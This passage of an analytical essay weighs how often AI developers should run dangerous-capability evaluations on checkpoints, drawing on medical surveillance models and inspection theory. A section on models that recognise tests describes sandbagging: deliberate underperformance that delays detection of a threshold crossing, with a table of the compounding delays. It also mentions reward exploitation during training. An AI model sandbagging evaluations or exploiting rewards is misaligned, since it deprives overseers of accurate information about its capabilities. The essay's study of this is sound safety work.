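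The fixed schedule does better here partly because it runs more evaluations, about 6.5 a year compared with the trigger's 5 at the average signal. With a fixed interval of 10.5 weeks, the two would do equally well. The trigger's real disadvantage comes when the signal is reassuring, because the developer then tests less often because of a signal that has stopped working.

Shiryaev's rule has this problem in an extreme form, as the last column of the table shows. If its model has every crossing raise the signal by three standard deviations, each flat reading is strong evidence against a crossing, so the estimated risk falls to almost zero every week and never accumulates. Only a chance high reading would then trigger an evaluation, about once every 90 weeks. Shiryaev's rule is the fastest method for detecting a visible jump but the worst for an invisible one, unless its model allows for crossings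 that don't raise the signal.

#### The full delay

No cheap reading will reveal an invisible jump, so the first part of the delay does not apply. The next table adds the other parts, assuming a sensitivity of 80% and four weeks to run an evaluation. Because some risk remains after each negative result, the trigger prompts an evaluation every 9 weeks at the average signal and every 17 weeks at the reassuring one.

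| Average delay in weeks | Average signal | Reassuring signal | Fixed eight-week schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the next evaluation starts | 4.5 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Running the evaluation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Repeats after misses | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.8 | 16.8 | 10.0 |

For a large visible jump, most of the delay would come from running the evaluation. Shiryaev's rule takes only a week to order one, so improving the statistics further would save little time. Faster evaluations would shorten the delay in every case.

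#### What κ limits

If the model is calibrated (its predicted risks match the true frequencies) and the evaluations are reliable, κ limits the probability that a crossing has gone undetected when the next evaluation starts, but not how long it has gone undetected. With a constant hazard $h$, a crossing goes undetected for about $\kappa/2h$ on average, so rarer crossings take longer to detect.

At a hazard of 1% a week, a crossing goes undetected for about 5 weeks on average. At 0.5%, crossings are half as frequent but go undetected for twice as long. In both cases, the probability that the lineage is over the threshold without anyone knowing, averaged over the interval, is about 5%, so κ is a reasonable limit if harm is proportional to the time a crossing goes undetected. It is too lenient on long delays if ten undetected weeks are more than twice as bad as five, for instance because the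 developer releases the model publicly in the meantime.

With a poorly calibrated model, even the limit on probability no longer holds. If the true hazard is 2% a week but the model estimates 1%, the evaluation still comes after 10.5 weeks, when the risk is 19% instead of 10%.

### Insensitive tests and racing developers

So far the sensitivity of the confirmatory evaluation has been fixed. In the theoretical model that Bova and colleagues published in December 2024, the chance of detection grows as a system's danger rises further past the threshold. With a constant test sensitivity $r$, a system $x$ units past the threshold escapes detection with probability $e^{-rx}$. In their examples, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5.

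The comparison is between two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and the less sensitive ones after 1.5. These figures are consistent with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. The less sensitive tests also miss just under 10% of crossings.

The gap widens if evaluators have few tests for the most dangerous capabilities. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond a danger level of 6, the better tests still miss only about 10% of crossings, but the weaker ones miss 40%. The average lag for the weaker tests shortens to 1.27 steps because it includes only the crossings that the tests eventually detect, and most of those come early. A developer that reported only its average lag could therefore look better as its tests got worse. If the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, both sets of tests miss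 more than 80% of crossings.

Bova and colleagues also consider developers racing to release their models first. As the rewards for speed grow, developers spend less on new tests. Their early tests keep working for a while, so the danger seems well understood. Once the systems outgrow those tests, the lag in noticing a crossing grows quickly. Racing may also mean fewer intermediate models to test, which makes each jump between tested models larger.

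Bova and colleagues assume the fall in spending, based on earlier models of technology races and not on data about AI companies' budgets. Their model also assumes no false positives and uses invented sensitivities, because, they say, the real ones cannot yet be estimated from published evaluation results.

Even so, the model raises a problem for any trigger. It assumes that repeating a test gives the same result until the system improves. If capability rises gradually on a scale with no upper limit, even constant testing with a sensitivity of 0.5 would let a system get an average of two units past the threshold before anyone noticed. More sensitive tests would reduce that average, but ordering the evaluation earlier would not.

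A large jump is easier to detect once the evaluation is run, because it takes the system well past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.5, tests would detect a crossing 78% of the time if it ended three units past the threshold, but only 22% of the time if it ended half a unit past it.

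## What changes because checkpoints are not stationary?

The joint model predicts a new patient's risk from the records of earlier patients, so it works only if he resembles them and PSA has the same relationship to risk in him as it did in them. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity. AI development violates it in several ways, and the most dangerous ones cause the confirmatory evaluation to be triggered too late.

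In the checkpoint model, the hazard is $h_0\exp(\alpha z + \gamma x)$. Stationarity means that the baseline $h_0$ and the coefficients stay fixed, and that a given score $z$ continues to reflect the same ability. Tomer and colleagues did not test this assumption in their biopsy simulation, because they drew the simulated men from the fitted model.

### A faster pace

If the true hazard is $c$ times the modelled one, the true risk when the trigger fires is

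$$1-(1-\kappa)^c.$$

Recent evidence suggests values for $c$. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In the underlying figures, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

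The table applies the formula with κ at 10%, assuming that the hazard rises in proportion to the pace.

| True hazard relative to the model | Where the figure comes from | True risk when the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low end of METR's range | 13% |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 14% |
| 2 times | METR's main estimate | 19% |
| 3 times | High end of METR's range | 27% |
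| 4 times | A second doubling | 34% |

The proportional assumption is probably too pessimistic for a trigger with a good proxy signal. If models improve faster, their scores also rise faster, which raises the modelled hazard. A covariate for training compute would not help in the same way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance with research. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, should reflect the change, but developers estimate it partly from benchmark scores.

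Expert forecasts would not have solved the problem either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If a developer had multiplied its modelled hazard by 1.3 but the true hazard had doubled, a trigger set at 10% modelled risk would still have fired at a true risk of 15%.

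The new pace may not last, or it may increase further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration could compound, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. But each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI has to provide ever more help just to keep the pace constant. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. If the hazard doubled every six months, a model recalibrated in January would be wrong by a factor of two again in July.

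### Scores that change their meaning

A new training method can change what a score predicts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A coefficient estimated on older models may not apply to reasoning models. For this reason, the PACE paper recommends refreshing the method's calibration set.

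Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, and cheap automated tests consist largely of such tasks. Training may therefore raise scores on these tests faster than it improves abilities that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to measure both kinds of ability. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, although the models continued to improve exponentially on some other capabilities.

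*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates this gap by comparing the length of task that benchmark trends imply a model can complete, at an 80% success rate, with data on real work inside two companies. The benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because it converts scores on one index into task lengths on another. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so last year's coefficients overstate the danger of this year's scores. A constant gap would not cause this error, because fitting the joint model to past cases would account for it.

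At first, an inflated score only wastes money. Suppose test questions leak into the training data, or the developer trains its models to do well on the benchmark, and the score rises by one standard deviation with no change in the dangerous ability. In the running example, the next evaluation then comes after 5.3 weeks instead of 10.5, and finds nothing. After several such false alarms, the estimated relation between the score and the hazard will weaken, which is dangerous because it delays evaluation when the ability really does increase. If the estimated effect falls from a doubling of the hazard per standard deviation to a 1.2-fold rise, a real jump of two standard deviations will lead to an evaluation after 7.3 weeks instead of 2.6.

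A saturated benchmark misleads in the other direction, because its score stays near the ceiling while the ability grows. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so even the estimate of the pace depends on tests that are becoming less sensitive to improvement.

Scores may also mean different things at different companies. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the second is right, combining lineages from several companies would provide more crossings but mix scores that are not comparable.

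### New tools for old weights

What people can do with a saved checkpoint can change even though its weights stay fixed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from an earlier generation, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. With new tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

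A negative result therefore applies only to a checkpoint tested with the tools available at the time. When somebody publishes a better tool, the hazard can jump, as it does at the end of a training stage, and another evaluation may be due immediately. But a developer can respond only to tools it knows about. If outsiders have access to the model, some may find a better method first and keep it secret.

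Barnett and Thiergart also argue that better elicitation could raise a dangerous ability and the ability meant to warn of it at the same time. The score on the cheap test would still rise, as long as evaluators used the new elicitation tools in it, but the rise would give no advance warning.

The threshold itself can move. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that Anthropic's policy once described a cyber capability with no threshold yet settled, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by additional expected harm, which depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 if anyone can download the weights. Under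 such a threshold, a release decision can put a model over the line without any change in its capability, and no test of the checkpoint would predict this.

### Models that recognise the test

Unlike a tumour, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier models can often recognise when they are being evaluated, and that this undermines the results if they then behave differently from how they would in real use. The benchmark measures how reliably a model distinguishes evaluation from real use and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. A developer choosing a proxy signal could use the second measurement to reject tests that models recognise easily.

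Recognising a test lowers a model's score only if the model then underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a hacking test and deliberately does badly, so that the developer installs weaker safeguards than are needed. A limited search found no published figure for how often current frontier models sandbag on dangerous-capability evaluations, so the size of the effect is unknown.

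We can still illustrate which case is worst by assuming the average signal from the running example, an ordinary sensitivity of 80%, and four weeks to run an evaluation. In the three cases we compare, underperformance lowers the cheap score by one standard deviation, spoils half of the confirmatory evaluations that would have been positive, or does both.

| What underperformance affects | Weeks between evaluations | Sensitivity | Average delay in weeks |
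|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test | 9 | 80% | 10.8 |
| The cheap test | 17 | 80% | 16.8 |
| The confirmatory evaluation | 9 | 40% | 22.0 |
| Both | 17 | 40% | 38.0 |

The delays compound because a missed crossing can't be caught until another evaluation, and the low score on the cheap signal postpones that evaluation. The 38-week estimate is optimistic because it holds only if misses are independent, and a model may underperform every time.

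Underperformance on both tests is also the hardest to notice. If a high score on the cheap test is followed by a negative evaluation, someone might investigate the discrepancy. If both results are low, their agreement counts as evidence in the joint model that the score is reliable. Each false negative also lowers the estimated hazard, which lengthens the next interval. The two tests are more likely to fail together if they use similar tasks, prompts and software, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the other.

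Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task is one possible defence, because it may force the model to use its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply training examples, such as known software flaws. It would not work for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody could write the examples.

### Observation times that carry information

In the PRIAS data, 464 men left surveillance because of their PSA readings or rectal examinations. The joint model accounts for these departures because it includes the same results. Another 685 men dropped out through anxiety or for unknown reasons, and Tomer and colleagues had to assume that they had the same risk as similar men who stayed. They warn that their results are invalid if data are missing for reasons the records do not explain.

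An AI developer often decides when to save a checkpoint, when to test it and when to abandon a training run using information that never enters the model, such as staff's own experience of the system or something odd in its output. Suppose the complete record would show ten crossings in 1,000 lineage-weeks, a hazard of 1% a week, but staff become worried about four of those ten lineages and stop work on them before any confirmatory evaluation. The data then contain six crossings in about the same time, and the model estimates a hazard of 0.6%. With κ at 10%, the interval between evaluations lengthens from 10.5 weeks to 17.6, and the true risk of a crossing within that interval is 16%. Stopping the four lineages was a sensible precaution, but it made the trigger less safe for the others.

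METR had a similar problem when it studied how much AI speeds up software developers. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the trial had become unreliable because participants withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the tasks they submitted no longer represented their work.

Outsiders see only the checkpoints that a company chooses to release, which adds another selection effect. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models rules out that reading, in his view, and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The difference matters for the trigger because the hazard would return to its old level after a single step but would stay higher permanently if the pace had increased.

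### Lineages that cross together

One man's cancer progresses independently of another's, but model lineages at the same developer share training data, algorithms, tools and staff, so one discovery can push several of them over a threshold in the same month.

This reduces the amount of information in the data. If the outcomes of $n$ lineages have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth about as much as

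$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty lineages are worth three. A model that ignores the correlation will report far more confidence in its hazard than it should.

A shared cause also makes it more likely that many lineages cross at once. If ten lineages each have a cumulative risk of 10% and are independent, the probability that five or more have crossed is about 1 in 600. If a shared cause makes either all of them cross or none, that probability is 1 in 10. The trigger works the same way in both cases because κ limits each lineage's risk separately. After a shared jump, the developer would need several confirmatory evaluations within the same few weeks, but the evaluation team may be able to run only one or two.

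### Recalibration and what it needs

The usual medical remedy is recalibration. For checkpoints, a constant $c$ would correct the baseline hazard for a change of pace, and a factor $s$ would correct the effect of a score that has changed its meaning:

$$h^{\text{new}} = c\,h_0\exp(s\,\alpha z).$$

A natural estimate of $c$ is the number of crossings observed, $O$, divided by the number that the old model expected, $E$.

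Suppose that the true hazard has doubled, and that in a year when the model expected two crossings, evaluators found four. The estimate of $c$ is 2, which is correct, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 5.1. A cautious modeller would combine the new data with a prior centred on no change. If the prior counts as much as $a$ crossings, the estimate becomes

$$\hat c = \frac{a+O}{a+E}.$$

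With $a=4$, this gives 1.33. The 10% trigger would then fire at a true risk of about 15%, which is better than 19% but still above the intended 10% after a year of evidence.

Detecting the change reliably takes much longer. A developer needs about 900 lineage-weeks of data to have an 80% chance of noticing that a hazard of 1% a week has doubled, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Collecting that much data from ten independent lineages would take nearly two years.

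Other remedies also run short of crossings:

- **Time-varying effects** let the baseline or the coefficients drift. With few crossings, the data cannot show which way they have drifted, but the model does at least become less certain. If the hazard could plausibly be half or twice the central estimate of 1%, averaging over that uncertainty shortens the wait from 10.5 weeks to about 8.5.
- **Down-weighting** reduces the influence of old data. If a crossing loses half its weight every six months and two occur each year, the weights of all past crossings add up to only about 1.4.
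- **Drift alarms** apply change detection to the model's own errors, such as an excess of positive evaluations. They signal that the model is wrong, but the developer still has to estimate the new values.

A change in the pace of progress is the easiest kind of drift to detect because cheap data can reveal it. Anterola and colleagues propose a procedure for automated AI research that measures progress, fits a baseline trend, and checks whether a new model breaks the trend. A developer could use this procedure as an alarm. Epoch AI fits several candidate curves and compares how well each predicts data not used to fit it. Neither method needs confirmatory results, but they only show that scores are rising faster. The developer still needs confirmatory evaluations to learn whether a given score indicates as much danger as before.

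#### Why the trigger makes the evidence scarce

More frequent evaluations would not shorten the 900 lineage-weeks by much, because they do not add crossings. But the trigger makes the shortage worse for low-scoring lineages. In the running example, a lineage whose score is two standard deviations below average is evaluated only every 42 weeks, so if low scores are no longer reassuring, the developer may not find out for most of a year.

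Errors can also reinforce each other. Suppose the pace has doubled and a lineage's score is one standard deviation too low. The model estimates a hazard of 0.5% a week when the true hazard is 2%. It therefore schedules the next evaluation after 21 weeks, when the true risk has reached 34%. The more the model underestimates the hazard, the later it schedules the evaluation that could correct it, which is a reason to run some evaluations at random, whatever the score.

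The results may be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a developer records such a case as negative when the model had in fact crossed the threshold, recalibration will move the estimated hazard in the wrong direction.

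### Patients change too

Medicine is not stationary either. According to Lodder and colleagues, the 2019 PRIAS model was built on data from men who had no MRI scans and only systematic biopsies, which sample the prostate in a standard pattern. When MRI arrived in 2015, PRIAS stopped limiting how many tissue samples could contain low-grade cancer at entry. In 2020 it raised the maximum PSA at entry from 10 to 20 ng/mL for men who had an MRI scan. Grading also varies between pathologists.

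Differences between hospitals are even larger. In the cohorts de Vos and colleagues used to check their model, the estimated risk of reclassification to grade group 2 (the lowest grade that counts as progression) ranged from 7% at a New York hospital to 73% in a group of Michigan practices.

So the objection is right that a medical model can't simply be left to run, but some relations held despite the changes. De Vos and colleagues found similar hazard ratios and accuracy when they restricted the analysis to men who had a scan before diagnosis. For AI, nobody has yet shown that the relation between a cheap score and a dangerous capability holds when the training method changes.

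The biggest difference is how much evidence accumulates between changes. PRIAS recorded 866 progressions in its first ten years, or about 430 in the five years between its two changes of entry rules, which is enough to re-estimate a baseline and several coefficients. An AI developer with two crossings a year would have only two to re-estimate from if its pace of progress or training methods changed every year.

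## When should the trigger fire, and what should back it up?

Under the 10% risk threshold κ, which is borrowed from medicine, a crossing missed for a week counts the same as one missed for a year. If harm grows with each week a crossing goes undetected, a developer can instead choose the interval between evaluations that minimises the sum of testing costs and harm from delay. For the most dangerous thresholds, that interval can be so short that a trigger saves nothing.

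### The best interval

Let $C$ be the cost of one confirmatory evaluation, $\Delta$ the number of weeks between evaluations, $\lambda$ the weekly hazard, and $\ell$ the harm done in each week that a crossing goes undetected. Testing costs $C/\Delta$ a week. A crossing has a probability of about $\lambda$ each week and then goes undetected for $\Delta/2$ weeks on average, so delay costs $\lambda\ell\Delta/2$ a week. The total is

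$$\frac{C}{\Delta} + \frac{\lambda\ell\Delta}{2}.$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The derivative is zero when

$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda\ell}}.$$

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the developer spends as much on testing as it loses through delay.

Operations researchers solved this problem decades ago for emergency generators, stored missiles and other equipment whose failure nobody notices until an inspection. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, call the solution by Richard Barlow, Frank Proschan and their colleagues the most famous. A textbook chapter by Nakagawa, also called *Inspection Policies*, gives the exact optimum for a constant hazard:

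$$e^{\lambda\Delta} - 1 - \lambda\Delta = \frac{\lambda C}{\ell}.$$

The square-root formula is an approximation that works when the risk per interval, $\lambda\Delta$, is small. It is accurate enough here, since with $C=1$, $\ell=2$ and a hazard of 4% a week, it gives 5 weeks and the exact equation gives 4.8.

Evaluations should run more often if they sometimes miss crossings. A correction by Kaio and Osaki multiplies the interval by $\sqrt{q/(2-q)}$, where $q$ is the evaluation's sensitivity. A sensitivity of 80% would shorten a 10-week interval to 8.2 weeks. The month an evaluation takes to run doesn't change the best interval, because it adds the same delay to every schedule.

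Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive the same kind of square-root interval for a deployed AI agent whose reliability drifts, with the variance of the weekly drift in place of the hazard. Using 2,611 scored recordings from an AI system that conducts job interviews, they found that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software update. They warn that the five-week figure is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes.

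### What this means for κ

In the running example, suppose each undetected week does harm equal to the cost of two evaluations, so $C=1$ and $\ell=2$. The table compares the best interval with the one that a fixed κ of 10% produces.

| Hazard per week | Best interval | Risk when the evaluation is due | Interval with κ fixed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 20 weeks | 5% | 42 weeks |
| 1% | 10 weeks | 10% | 10.5 weeks |
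| 4% | 5 weeks | 18% | 2.6 weeks |

The best κ is roughly $\sqrt{2C\lambda/\ell}$, so it should fall when the hazard falls. A fixed κ is about right at the average hazard, but when the signals indicate a low hazard, it makes the wait for an evaluation more than twice as long as it should be.

In inspection theory, Munford and Shahani's rule is a close equivalent of a fixed κ because it keeps the probability of failure between inspections constant. Nakagawa compares it with the optimum for a unit that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The constant-probability rule makes the first inspection at time 246 instead of the optimal 206, while the hazard is still low. By the fourteenth inspection, it inspects too often, with a gap of 34 instead of the optimal 47.

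In a similar example from Kaio and Osaki, the constant-probability rule costs only 0.3% more than the optimum. The hazards in the table vary more widely, and a fixed κ costs about 30% more than the best interval at the lowest hazard and 20% more at the highest. I would not reject a fixed κ on those figures alone.

The better argument against a fixed κ is that the hazard estimate may be wrong. Suppose a falsely reassuring signal produces an estimate of 0.25% when the true hazard is 1%. With a fixed κ, the interval is then four times as long as it should be, and the total cost is 2.3 times the minimum. With the square-root formula, the interval is only twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is about 1.25 times the minimum.

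A developer does not need a constant hazard to apply this. It can add up the cumulative risks $R_k$ for each week since the last negative evaluation and run the next one when

$$\ell\sum_k R_k \ge C.$$

The left side is the expected harm to date from an undetected crossing, and the evaluation is due once that harm equals the cost of the evaluation. With weekly checkpoints, this rule gives waits of 20, 10 and 5 weeks for the three hazards in the table. Barlow's algorithm uses the same equation for its initial guess at the first inspection date. The rule is only approximately optimal when the hazard changes from week to week, but it needs only the risk estimates that the trigger already produces. It waits longer than a fixed κ at high hazards, so a cautious developer could calculate both dates and use the earlier one.

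### How harmful is an undetected week?

With this formula, the hard quantity to set is $\ell$ instead of κ. Anterola and colleagues propose estimating $\ell$ for misuse by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the probability that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtracting the harm that would happen without AI. They describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrative priors, and they found too little evidence to set a number for biology.

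The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, explains why AI developers mostly set limits on capabilities instead of risks. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers lack both. Limiting the probability of crossing a capability threshold avoids part of this problem, but choosing that limit sensibly still requires some estimate of harm.

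Rough figures can show the range of $\ell$. If an evaluation costs $1 million and an undetected crossing brings a 1 in 500 chance of disaster each week, then $\ell$ is 2 for a disaster that costs $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law SB 53. For a disaster that costs $100 billion, which is still below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, $\ell$ is 200.

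With $\ell=200$ and a hazard of 1% a week, the best interval is one week, so the developer in the running example should evaluate every checkpoint, and the trigger no longer saves any evaluations. Each evaluation takes about four weeks, so the developer would have to run four at once. At this $\ell$, a 10-week interval would be best only if the hazard were 0.01% a week, or about one crossing in 190 years. Risk-triggered evaluation therefore suits thresholds that are distant or only moderately dangerous. Near a catastrophic threshold, the developer should assume that the model has crossed it, or stop and wait for the evaluation result.

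$\ell$ should count only the harm that earlier detection would prevent. Zhang and Esposito prove more generally that an evaluation has no value if its result cannot change what the firm does. A developer with no safeguards ready gains little from learning of a crossing a week sooner unless it is willing to halt the work. $\ell$ also rises with access. If moving a model from a sealed research environment to the public multiplies the harm by 100, the best interval becomes one tenth as long.

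$C$ may also be less than what the evaluation costs, since early results can prevent waste. *EvalStop* (2026) examined training runs in which a model learns to exploit its reward measure instead of improving. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time by stopping bad runs early, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. These tests were cheap, so the result does not carry over to human trials.

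### SaferAI's objection

In December 2025, SaferAI objected to letting the pace of testing depend on visible progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Google DeepMind only 10% for evaluation frequency, because the company would test more often if progress seemed to outrun its safety margin. SaferAI argues that by the time anyone notices a jump in progress, it may be larger than the developer's mitigations can handle, so it prefers frequent testing at a guaranteed pace.

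To meet its full criterion, a developer must set an evaluation frequency in both calendar time and effective compute, and give reasons for the choice. Anthropic scored 100% for the rule it has since dropped. Naver, a South Korean company that promised to test every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, scored 90%. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less. The standard is demanding, since METR had found some requirement on evaluation frequency in nine of twelve policies.

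The objection applies to a trigger used alone. A signal that fails to rise can postpone the evaluation for months, as the 42-week interval shows. A maximum interval between evaluations limits this delay by requiring a test whatever the signal does. To meet SaferAI's criterion, the developer could set the limit at 12 weeks or a doubling of effective compute, whichever comes first. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the 12-week limit would come first, but if it grew 81-fold, it would double in about eight weeks and require a test then.

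Even with quarterly evaluations, capabilities can jump too far for the existing safeguards before the next evaluation, so the developer also needs a safety buffer below the threshold. The buffer has to cover the longest wait for an evaluation, the evaluation itself and the time needed to build safeguards. If these take 12, 4 and 12 weeks, effective compute grows 3.3-fold at the slower growth rate and nearly 11-fold at the faster one. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer would have been enough only at the slower rate. A buffer measured in compute doesn't help if the jump comes from a new tool or training method.

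Developers can take smaller steps between tests when they try new methods. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed first trying a new algorithm or dataset with far less computing power than the leading models use, then pausing to test the result. If the small model is unexpectedly good, the developer can stop before the large run. Hillebrandt also proposed testing more often as training approaches the level of the best existing model. He acknowledges that some abilities emerge only late in training, so a small trial can look harmless.

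Together these measures address most of SaferAI's objection, but they do so by making the schedule depend less on the trigger. They also work only if the safeguards exist in time.

### Four backstops

**A maximum interval** between evaluations catches crossings that don't change the signal. The developer can set its length with the square-root formula, using the lowest hazard it would still find plausible if its signals turned out to be worthless. In the running example, a lowest hazard of 0.7% a week gives a maximum of 12 weeks. The interval must not depend on the score, or it would fail when the signal does.

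**Tests at known changes** catch jumps whose cause the developer can see coming. New training methods, new tools and wider deployment all qualify. Suppose that a change has a probability $p$ of causing a crossing and the next routine evaluation is $w$ weeks away. Testing immediately is worth the cost if

$$p > \frac{C}{\ell w}.$$

With five weeks to wait, the probability has to exceed 10% to justify a test when $\ell$ is 2, but only 0.1% when $\ell$ is 200. A test before public release is therefore easy to justify even if the model has hardly changed.

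A list of known changes will never be complete. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied became noticeably more or less reliable between recorded updates. Its suppliers could alter the underlying model without changing its name, and the mix of users shifted. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that many of the relevant events are visible only inside the company, so outside evaluators depend on the developer to report them, and the two sides may disagree about whether an event calls for a new assessment.

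A CUSUM alarm quickly catches jumps that show up in the cheap signal. It should compare each lineage with its own recent level, so that a rise from a low score can also set it off.

**Random audits** send some checkpoints to a confirmatory evaluation regardless of their scores. They are slow to find an invisible jump. If each weekly checkpoint has a 10% chance of an audit, an audit reaches the crossing an average of nine weeks after the first checkpoint over the threshold. Audits are mainly useful for measuring the miss rate, the share of checkpoints that had crossed the threshold but that the trigger passed over. No other backstop gives an unbiased estimate of it.

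If 30 audits find no crossing, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 10%, because a 10% rate would produce 30 clean audits in a row only 4% of the time. This bound is loose, and reaching it takes nearly six years with one lineage and weekly checkpoints. With ten lineages it would take seven months if they were independent, but they probably are not. If the evaluation finds only 80% of crossings, the bound rises to about 12%.

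Who picks the audited checkpoints also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to prepare, and that inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and restaurants all make unannounced visits. They say surprise visits to an AI company would be burdensome, since evaluators need vetting, secure devices and access to staff. An outside party could avoid much of that burden by choosing at random from checkpoints the developer has already saved. Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators who stay at the company continuously. Where that isn't yet possible, they recommend regular assessments with extra ones after important events, which is close to setting a maximum interval between evaluations and also testing at known changes.

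### The schedules compared

The next table applies these rules to the running example. Each cell gives the figure for the average signal first, then for a signal one standard deviation below average. The visible jump is three standard deviations, the level can drift in the joint model, and the CUSUM alarm produces one false alarm per 100 readings. Delays run from the crossing to the start of the evaluation and are rounded to the nearest half week. The calculation assumes reliable evaluations and leaves out tests at known changes, whose number depends on the developer.

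| Rule | Evaluations a year | Weeks to notice a visible jump | Weeks to notice an invisible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every eight weeks | 6.5 / 6.5 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Risk trigger alone (κ = 10%) | 4.7 / 2.4 | 2 / 3 | 5.5 / 11 |
| Trigger, 12-week maximum and CUSUM | 5.0 / 4.6 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 6 |
| The same, with 10% random audits | 7.9 / 7.6 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 |

Using the trigger alone requires the fewest evaluations, but most of the reduction comes from lineages with reassuring signals, where a jump that doesn't show in the signals takes 11 weeks to find. The 12-week maximum removes much of that danger, but it also removes most of the reduction in evaluations.

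The trigger's remaining advantage is a faster response. A fixed schedule with about five evaluations a year would take five weeks on average to detect a jump, whether or not it is visible in the cheap tests. With the same number of evaluations, the trigger with a maximum interval and CUSUM detects a visible jump in a week and a half, and takes only slightly longer than the fixed schedule to detect an invisible one. A developer that believes most dangerous jumps will show in its cheap tests should prefer this combination. If it doubts its cheap tests, a fixed schedule is simpler and no worse.

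Audits are expensive at this rate, adding about three evaluations a year. They also find invisible jumps less efficiently than evenly spaced tests, because the random gaps between audits are sometimes very long. A fixed schedule of 7.9 evaluations a year would find these jumps in 3.3 weeks on average. The purpose of the audits is to measure the miss rate, and the developer could run them less often once it has that measurement.

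*Who Drifted* (2026), a study of automated grading, found a similarly modest advantage for escalation. It used a cheap AI judge to monitor a system and a stronger, more expensive judge to check it. In one setting, a policy that called the strong judge mainly when something looked wrong cost 28% as much as using it throughout, and failed to detect 53% of the changes before the run ended. Sending a fixed 20% of cases to the strong judge cost 33% as much and missed 50%. Escalation was somewhat cheaper and about as reliable, but both policies missed far too many changes for a safety test. Using the strong judge on every case detected changes fastest.

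### A test on past checkpoints

Developers do not have to wait for new crossings to find out whether a trigger works. They can replay the rule on checkpoints they have already saved, using thresholds that earlier models have crossed, such as completing a particular cyber range. The test could run as follows:

1. Before looking at the results, write down the cheap signal, κ, the maximum interval, the CUSUM settings and the priors.
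2. Fit the model only to lineages that are older than the one under test.
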